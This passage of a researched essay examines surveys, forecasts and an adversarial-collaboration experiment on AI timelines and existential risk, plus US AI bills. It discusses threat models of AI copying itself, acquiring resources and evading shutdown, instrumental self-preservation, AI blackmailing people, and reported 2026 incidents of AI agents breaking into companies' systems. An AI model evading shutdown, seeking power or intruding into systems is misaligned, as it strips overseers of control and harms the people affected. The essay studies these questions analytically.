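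China provides a partial check on the American explanations, since its leaders face no midterm elections or campaign donors. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement that governments issued at the British summit. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and listed "unintended issues of control" among the risks. China's signature suggests that American electoral politics was not necessary for official concern, although a joint declaration commits a government to much less than a law would.

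### Three bills before Congress

In June 2026 the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By 4 December, Congress had three more serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

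| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for a model's unintended actions and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

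The September incidents and the November elections, in which the Democrats won control of Congress, help explain why legislators became bolder after June. Forecasts had more influence on what they wrote. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities and to keep people in charge of development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Such a provision makes little sense unless legislators believe AI might soon improve itself. That feedback loop is central to *AI 2027*, and the AAAI panel wanted to reassure the public about the same idea in 2009.

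The bill's schedule fits the forecasts less well. The commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, or in July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the limits on automated research would take effect after research had already been automated, and the government would have to rely on the emergency power until they did.

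## What surveys of researchers show about timelines and concern

In 2016, White House officials gave less weight to a survey of AI experts than to what they took to be the private-sector consensus. Researchers have since run much larger surveys, some with questions about both when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it might be. These make it possible to check whether the people who expect it soonest also worry about it most.

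### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small research organisation, led surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023, asking nearly identical questions each time. Etzioni had asked AAAI's Fellows only about dates, but Grace and her colleagues also asked about harm. In 2023, 2,778 researchers responded, about 15% of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimated when such machines would be feasible, even if nobody adopted them.

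| Measure | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every job | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who wanted society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

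The main date hardly moved in the first six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported almost the same date, 2060, from researchers first contacted in 2019. The date then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT. Grace and her colleagues invited authors from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, but authors from the original two gave answers similar to the full group's, so the wider pool does not explain the change.

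The latest published survey is from October 2023, before most of the progress that has since shortened other people's forecasts. Grace wrote in *FAQ*, a defence of the surveys' methods, that she had run another survey in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon".

### How much the wording matters

In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The others gave the chance that it would arrive within ten, twenty or forty years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports a similar gap, 29 years versus 46. The published dates combine answers to both versions of the question.

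The gap between tasks and jobs is larger still. In 2023, respondents predicted that machines would be able to do every job 69 years after they could do every task, even though jobs consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The jobs question also differed in that it followed questions about four particular occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, and didn't include the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median chance of reaching the milestone within twenty years was 10% for tasks and 0.01% for jobs.

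A sceptic can cite 2116 and an advocate can cite 2047 from the same survey. The change between two waves is more informative than either date because the questions were worded the same way in both.

Answers to questions about danger can depend even more on how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. The participants were members of the public, though, and AI researchers are more used to numbers. Grace also doubts that researchers who write 5% mean a tiny probability, since they could easily have written 0% or 1%.

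### Whether concern moved with the date

Support for safety research rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, while the forecast date for the milestone stayed near 2060. It rose by only two points between 2022 and 2023, when the date moved 13 years earlier. The time remaining until the milestone shows the same pattern, falling from 45 years to 38 in the first period and from 38 to 24 in the second. If shorter timelines made safety research more respectable, support should have risen most in the second period.

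This counts against the timelines explanation, but the question is an awkward measure of support. Respondents said whether society should give safety research more priority than it currently did. Someone who wanted more in 2022 and still wanted more in 2023, after the field had grown, gave the same answer both times while supporting a larger field. The definition also covered any research mainly aimed at reducing AI's risks, so respondents could favour it without caring about extinction.

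Concern about extremely bad outcomes did not rise as timelines shortened. The median probability that respondents gave to such an outcome stayed at 5%, while the average fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The share of respondents who put the probability at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Using systems like ChatGPT may have reassured some researchers while also persuading them that progress was fast, but the survey had no question that could confirm this.

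These are comparisons between whole groups. Grace and colleagues do not report whether the individuals who gave the earliest dates were also the most worried, but they have published the anonymised answers, so others could check. The closest result they report is that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest, and their median estimate of the probability of extinction or a similar catastrophe was 10%, compared with 5% for those who studied in Europe or North America. This is consistent with a link between earlier dates and greater concern, but the groups may differ in many other ways, and their medians were all 5% on the broader question about extremely bad outcomes.

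Respondents also read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable AI would follow its instructions to the letter, even where these fail to capture what people want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. Ng had taken a stronger version of that position in 2015.

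Many researchers who took the danger seriously still distrusted the worries of people outside the field. In 2023, 55% of survey respondents thought that concern about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. The AAAI panel had wanted to reassure the public about the idea of an intelligence explosion in 2009, but the median respondent to the 2023 survey gave about an even chance that the argument for one was broadly correct.

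### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such differences. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) He surveyed 111 experts, about two-thirds of them academics and ten of them safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found two clusters of beliefs in their answers.

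People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a badly behaved AI, and that others overstated catastrophic risk. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought that researchers should be concerned. Etzioni's claim that a smart machine need not have goals fits the "controllable tool" view. Because the claim is about how AI will behave, a person can hold it whatever their timeline or values.

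The clusters are loose because Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Many people must therefore hold some beliefs from each cluster.

The 42% of respondents who agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about" were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was modest (0.33), so differences on one question account for about 11% of the differences on the other. Field did not ask respondents to forecast a date for AGI. In much of his analysis, "timelines" means preferences about when people should build AGI, which reflect values as well as views about risk.

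About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Those people may have had nearer-term catastrophes in mind, or they may have agreed with the first statement because agreeing with it committed them to very little.

### Does unfamiliarity cause low concern?

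Field suggests that much scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the research. His main example is instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different aims will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. In his summary, Field reports that 21% of experts had heard of it, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and the rest knew a little about it.

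Experts who knew the concept better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Familiarity had almost no relation to whether they thought researchers should be concerned (0.09). It is also unclear whether familiarity affects concern or the reverse, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and safety researchers learn the vocabulary as part of their job.

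The correlations can't establish that either side holds its view because it lacks knowledge. Experts who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly specialised topic in machine learning, were more likely to think AGI too far away to worry about. That correlation was 0.28, slightly stronger than the one between knowledge of instrumental convergence and concern. By Field's reasoning, a sceptic could claim that people worry about AGI because they don't know enough machine learning.

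Field tested cause and effect once, by randomly assigning participants to read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. This counts slightly against Field's explanation, because if ignorance were the main obstacle, a clear account from Russell should have helped. It does not rule the explanation out, because only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, and a few minutes is little time to change anyone's mind.

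### How 3% and 78% can both be right

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The team, at University College London, analysed 4,260 responses from people who had written AI papers. The survey ran in June and July 2024, and the paper appeared in March 2026. The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. They sorted 3,718 written answers by hand, placing some in more than one category.

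| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to choose one worry, whereas Field asked whether a danger deserved any concern. Someone who worries most about misinformation, and less about losing control of AI, would count towards Field's 78% but not towards O'Donovan and colleagues' 3%. Field also used the word "catastrophic", which covers disasters well short of extinction, and he mentioned the danger to people who might not have thought of it themselves.

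In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% of the respondents who rated eleven possible harms thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh. Yet more than half of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Someone who puts that chance at 5% thinks it will probably not happen, and may reasonably worry more about a harm that is already happening.

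The 3% figure for existential risk also depends on how the team, mainly Karanam, sorted the answers. They put alignment and control, "advanced AI" and human disempowerment in separate categories. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam acknowledges that "the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

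O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Their data don't fully support this, since 51% of respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable and only 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% versus 1%) and much less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%). Belief in AGI is therefore associated with concern about it, although calling AGI inevitable doesn't imply when it will arrive, and most believers named a different worry. Believers were also more likely to worry about privacy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that thinking about AGI makes people neglect present harms.

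### Safety leaders and the expert panel in 2026

In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety gave forecasts before a summit on existential risk. Two months later, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regularly surveyed group of AI scientists, executives, economists and policy researchers, answered a similar question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results.

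| | Safety leaders, February | Expert panel, April–May |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AGI can do | More than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile |
| Cost | Less than human workers | At most five times as much as human labour |
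| Availability | Feasible, even if nobody uses it | On sale |
| Median year for a 25% chance | 2030 | 2039, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Median year for a 50% chance | 2033 | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |

The medians are 17 years apart, but the panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is in about 2057 if we interpolate between 2050 and the panel's conditional 75% date of 2065. The gap is therefore closer to 24 years, though combining medians in this way is only approximate.

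Differences in how the two groups defined AGI do not seem to explain the gap between their forecasts. The leaders' definition requires AGI to do physical work, and some of them said their dates would have been earlier without that requirement. The panel's definition sets a higher standard and requires AGI to be on sale, but that seems unlikely to account for two decades. The panellists were also predicting when most of them would agree that AGI existed, and experts might argue about that for some time after it arrived.

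The leaders' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. That survey had no matching question for the panel, but 57.5% of the panel's experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

AI has already progressed faster than some of the panel's shorter-range forecasts. Before the survey closed, AI could complete software tasks nearly as long as the experts had forecast for the end of 2026. They did not expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success until 2030. By December 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so 2030 looks too late, though "often" may not mean 80% of the time. In an earlier round, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters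 Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast a score of 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's questions soon after that survey closed.

Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel twenty years before it solved a long-standing open mathematical problem, but AI has already solved many such problems.

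These errors make the panel's date of 2050 look too late, but they do not prove the safety leaders right. Forecasters who misjudge AI's progress on a test may still be right about how far it is from being able to replace a professional. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

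### What selection does to the comparison

People who think AGI is a century away seldom give up another career to prepare for it. A survey of safety leaders will therefore find short timelines among them even if timelines have no effect on how outsiders judge safety research.

Suppose half of 1,000 researchers expect AGI by 2035 and the other half expect it after 2060. If 5% of the first group and 1% of the second go to work on AI safety, the safety community will have 25 members from the first group and five from the second. About 83% of its members will then expect AGI by 2035, compared with 50% of all the researchers, even though nobody has changed their mind. Timelines affect who joins the field in this example, but the example doesn't show whether the other 970 researchers respect the field.

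Survey results also depend on who is invited and who volunteers. Critics of the February survey complained that the organisers had invited people mainly from one part of the safety community. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. That figure comes from forecasters who had chosen to take part in an earlier exercise about AI progress, and people who expect little to happen have less reason to volunteer.

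Selection can also make the link between timelines and concern look weaker inside the community. People who expect advanced AI late but join anyway probably have some other strong reason to worry, such as a belief that alignment is very hard, so they are more worried than most people with similar timelines. Among the 59 leaders, those with earlier forecasts tended to give higher estimates of risk, but the correlation was only −0.25. It may be stronger among researchers in general.

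The leaders' timelines were more clearly related to their priorities. Those who gave a date of 2032 or earlier leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who gave later dates leaned towards spending less. The second group was still concerned about catastrophe. The leaders as a whole most wanted extra effort on the risk of a few people using AI to seize power.

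A better test would follow the same people over time and check whether those who moved their forecasts earlier also became more worried. The expert panel could support this, because 264 of its experts and superforecasters answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. They raised their estimates of how important AI would be by 2040, but the Institute's report does not compare these changes with changes in concern. An adversarial collaboration approached the question more directly by having worried and sceptical forecasters examine each other's reasons.

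### Who pays for the surveys and who frames them

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two of the largest donors to AI safety, paid for the AI Impacts surveys, so the same donors funded both safety research and the best-known evidence that AI researchers wanted more of it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics suggest that these connections influenced the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer, saying that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected that respondents had to assume somebody would eventually build high-level machine intelligence. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen.

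Grace answers that funding for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please donors. Much of the money went to paying respondents $50 each, to attract people with no special interest in the subject. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so the figure cannot come only from people who were already worried.

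Differences in who responded could still have affected other results. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* noted that some known groups were up to about 1.5 times as likely to respond as others. If worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to answer as the rest, the 38% who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome would correspond to about 29% of everyone invited. The error would be meaningful, but these researchers would still be a large minority.

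Dietterich's objection to the framing is harder to answer with statistics. Telling people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist removes one of the main reasons to think the danger is small. The resulting 5% is a conditional probability, and a newspaper that reports it as the chance that AI will wipe out humanity leaves out the condition. However, the survey's separate questions about extinction did not include that assumption, and their medians were 5% or 10%.

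O'Donovan and colleagues also object to treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Grace accepts that their forecasts are unreliable, but she thinks they are worth having because people used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. She criticizes the London survey for, among other things, its response rate, which she puts at 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Their figure counts the 7,595 people who began the survey, out of 99,516 invited, while Grace's counts only the 4,260 included in the analysis. Both rates are well below the 15% that Grace achieved, and the London team offered no payment.

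Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, also objected that Grace and her colleagues had invited authors from six leading venues but not from FAccT or the other main conference on AI ethics. Adding authors from those two conferences might not have changed the medians much in such a large sample. But by leaving them out, the organisers also set a boundary on who counted as an AI researcher, of the kind Gieryn described.

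## An experiment on why people disagree about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what would change people's minds about AI risk, which surveys rarely show. It recruited eleven people who thought AI very unlikely to destroy humanity and eleven who thought it a serious possibility, and paid them to spend eight weeks studying one another's reasons. The method, adversarial collaboration, requires opponents to describe each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in 2024, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

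### The 2022 tournament

The experiment followed a larger forecasting tournament that the institute held from June to October 2022. The median AI expert there gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. Their estimates of the chance of extinction, which Narayanan and Kapoor later cited, differed by a factor of about eight. Participants had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much.

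The two groups differed far less about the near future. Experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035; later scoring showed that both dates were too late. It is hard to see how timelines could explain an eightfold gap on extinction when the groups were only five years apart on this milestone.

Scott Alexander suspected a simpler explanation, that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. The 2023 experiment gave participants more time and a single subject.

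### Eight weeks of argument

The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. For the concerned group, the institute began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the experiment, then searched more widely for safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. It chose people it expected to put the risk above 10%. The size of the gap between the groups therefore reflects how the institute selected them, and the concerned group is more representative of one funder's network than of AI experts.

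The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics read essays by Karnofsky, and most of them questioned experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, participants had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

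The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI risk that spring. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2%, and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%.

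Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle, since each group could list most of the other's best arguments. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' description of the concerned group's case left out the argument that survival requires many things to go right. Still, 80 hours of study moved the sceptics very little. This is stronger evidence against the idea that scepticism comes mainly from unfamiliarity than Field's study, which used short reading passages.

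### How to measure a crux

The participants and the institute's staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these, and the institute asked them to spend about an hour on each of four others. Nearly all the questions concerned events before the end of 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the existential risk if it did.

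A good crux for one person has to be reasonably likely to come out either way, and the answer has to matter. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts existential risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and her estimate would rise to 28% if that happened. For her forecasts to be consistent, it must fall to about 15.7% if it does not. In plain percentage points, the answer will on average move her by

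0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 ≈ 5.6 points

The institute used a logarithmic version, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. On that scale, the answer to Alice's question would give her about 2% of the information she would get from knowing for certain whether AI causes a catastrophe. That figure was typical of the concerned group's better cruxes.

A crux is a question whose answer should bring two people's estimates closer together. The institute's strongest crux was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Blake and Yael, both pseudonyms, were the pair with the median result on this question.

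| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Existential risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Existential risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael now differ by 22.7 points. They would differ by about 30 points if evaluators found the abilities and by 19 if they did not. Combining their forecasts gives the discovery a 22% chance, so their average gap afterwards would be about 21.7 points, one point smaller than today. Rosenberg and colleagues instead report a reduction of 1.2 points, or about 5%, apparently because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

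The gap shrinks in this calculation because Yael's probability for the discovery is higher than the combined forecast. If Blake and Yael had agreed about how likely it was, learning the answer would not have reduced their average gap in percentage points. A near-term question can therefore settle much of a dispute only if the two sides expect different answers and would draw similar conclusions from them. The timelines explanation predicts this pattern, but the institute found little of it.

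However, the 5% figure partly results from the sceptics' low starting estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate above 1%. The institute also examined each question separately, so it did not learn how people would react to several surprises at once.

### What each side would learn by 2030

The table gives median answers for six questions. ("Yes" and "no" refer to whether the event happens by 2030.)

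| Event | Chance: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate: yes / no | Sceptics' risk estimate: yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
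| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |

Participants expected to learn little about risk from most milestones of capability and economic growth. Mathematics is the most striking case, because AI's results there have since persuaded people such as Patel to shorten their timelines. In 2023, the sceptics gave AI a better chance of solving novel mathematical problems than the concerned group did, and the median sceptic did not expect the outcome to change their view of the risk. If the sceptics judged their own reactions correctly, recent progress in mathematics should have barely changed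 their minds about extinction.

The sceptics would have taken a demonstration of dangerous behaviour much more seriously. A finding that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown would have multiplied the median sceptic's estimate by ten, but only to 1%. The concerned group would have become less worried if years passed without such a finding. Whether one would emerge was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents, counting both the ten-minute and one-hour versions of the question. This supports the view that different standards of evidence divide the two sides. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, are closer to the evidence the sceptics wanted than any benchmark score, but a break-in alone does not meet the question's criteria.

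Apart from such demonstrations, the groups were watching for different developments. The concerned group cared most about alignment research and war between major powers, while the sceptics cared about new lethal technologies and about AI systems that seek power or interfere in elections.

Each group's most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, these people were alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares. If the researchers became much less worried, the concerned group would too, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not have changed their views at all. One explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The question about these researchers was also the one most likely to widen the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants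 assumed that if someone whose reasoning they trusted changed their mind, it would mean good new evidence had appeared, so they were probably not planning to defer to their peers. Even so, the answers show whom each side considered a competent judge, which is close to what Gieryn meant by the boundary of a science.

These conditional forecasts are fragile. One question was about two hypothetical incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. Concerned participants' median estimate of the risk after such incidents was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question. When they spent an hour, it was 17%, which was below their initial estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The concerned group had expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but some of them lowered their estimates during the project because of the attention from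 policymakers.

### Powerful AI by 2100, then four centuries

The institute defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the groups disagreed about when AI would have displaced humans as the main force deciding the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

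The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. AI might still need people for a long tail of important tasks, as with self-driving cars. Robots might improve more slowly than software, and AI would need them to control physical resources. Training data might run out. The median sceptic also saw a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group put this at 4%. Its members expected human-level AI to speed up AI research, and thought it could act without robots, through computers or by paying and blackmailing people.

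The groups disagreed less when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in average well-being.

| When AI causes severe harm | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not before 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(These are medians of separate answers, so the columns need not add up to 100%.) Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group put the chance of severe harm at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The sceptics evidently did not believe that advanced AI was safe, but they expected most of the danger to come after 2100, beyond the period the main question covered.

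The groups agreed less than those two figures suggest, because they were mostly worried about different harms. The concerned group's median estimates for the various routes to extinction by 2100 add up to about 15%, nearly half of their total for severe harm in that period. The sceptics' estimates add up to about 0.06%, less than a hundredth of their total, because they were thinking mainly of disasters that humanity would survive.

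### Whether the dispute is "secretly still mostly about timelines"

Ajeya Cotra has argued that the dispute over AI risk is "secretly still mostly about timelines" once takeoff speed is counted as part of timelines. Two people may both expect powerful AI this century but disagree about when the dangerous period will begin, because one thinks AI will overtake humanity within a few years and the other thinks that will take centuries.

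The experiment supports this argument. The medians of 2045 and 2450 are 405 years apart, and one sceptic said he would view the risk very differently if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. The next-best crux for bringing the groups together, after the one about copying and shutdown, was also about speed. It was whether the computation needed for the best performance in a major area of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month. Participants took such a drop as a sign that AI was improving itself.

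A rough calculation, using invented figures for the chance that AI displaces humans before 2100, suggests how much of the disagreement timing could explain. Suppose that an AI catastrophe can happen only after displacement, and that the concerned group puts the chance of displacement at 80%. Their final estimate of a 20% risk of catastrophe then implies that a quarter of such displacements end in catastrophe. If the sceptics accepted that proportion but put the chance of displacement at only 10%, they would estimate the risk at 2.5%. Their actual estimate was 0.12%, about twenty times lower. Timing alone would explain the whole gap only if they put the chance of displacement at about 0.5%, which would be surprisingly low for people who gave powerful AI a 90% chance.

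Part of the remaining disagreement was about what goals AI systems would have. Many concerned participants expected instrumental convergence to make advanced systems dangerous with almost any goal. The sceptics accepted that this was possible but saw no good evidence that it was likely. One sceptic estimated a 15% chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction, and suspected that other sceptics would find that high.

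The participants also disagreed about what a fast takeoff would imply. They forecast the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower figure than every concerned participant. But ten of the 22 thought such growth would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that AI productive enough to transform the economy would be dangerous, and others that people must have learned to control it if they had survived to enjoy the growth. Agreeing on how likely such growth was would therefore not have led the participants to agree about the risk.

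Counting all this as "timelines" stretches the word, because in the usual sense the two groups had nearly the same timeline for powerful AI. The date when AI displaces humans depends on AI's abilities, but also on robots, adoption, regulation and whether people choose to hand over control. Someone who expects people to keep control will give a late date for that reason, so their optimism about safety may cause the late date rather than result from it. Cotra is right that the expected pace of change after powerful AI is central, but shorter forecasts for powerful AI would not necessarily win over people who expect a slow aftermath.

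### Long chains of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues also found a disagreement that was not specific to AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group noted that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and found it more surprising that people would go on living safely beside something more intelligent.

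Both sides then reasoned about long chains of events. The sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five, and each has a one-in-four chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. The concerned group listed the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. If there are five, each with a 95% chance, the chance of survival is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and the risk is about 23%. These invented figures nearly reproduce the groups' starting estimates of 0.10% and 25%, and most of the difference comes from which outcome each group treats as normal.

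The sceptics also gave much less weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disputed whether this was a general difference in outlook. One said the concerned group might trust such arguments only about AI, which would look like special pleading. Another thought the difference came from the two groups' positions in the debate, since people who predict a break with history have to explain why it will happen, while their opponents can point to the record. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong whoever makes them, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a bad sign. The experiment did not examine how the same people reason about other subjects, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

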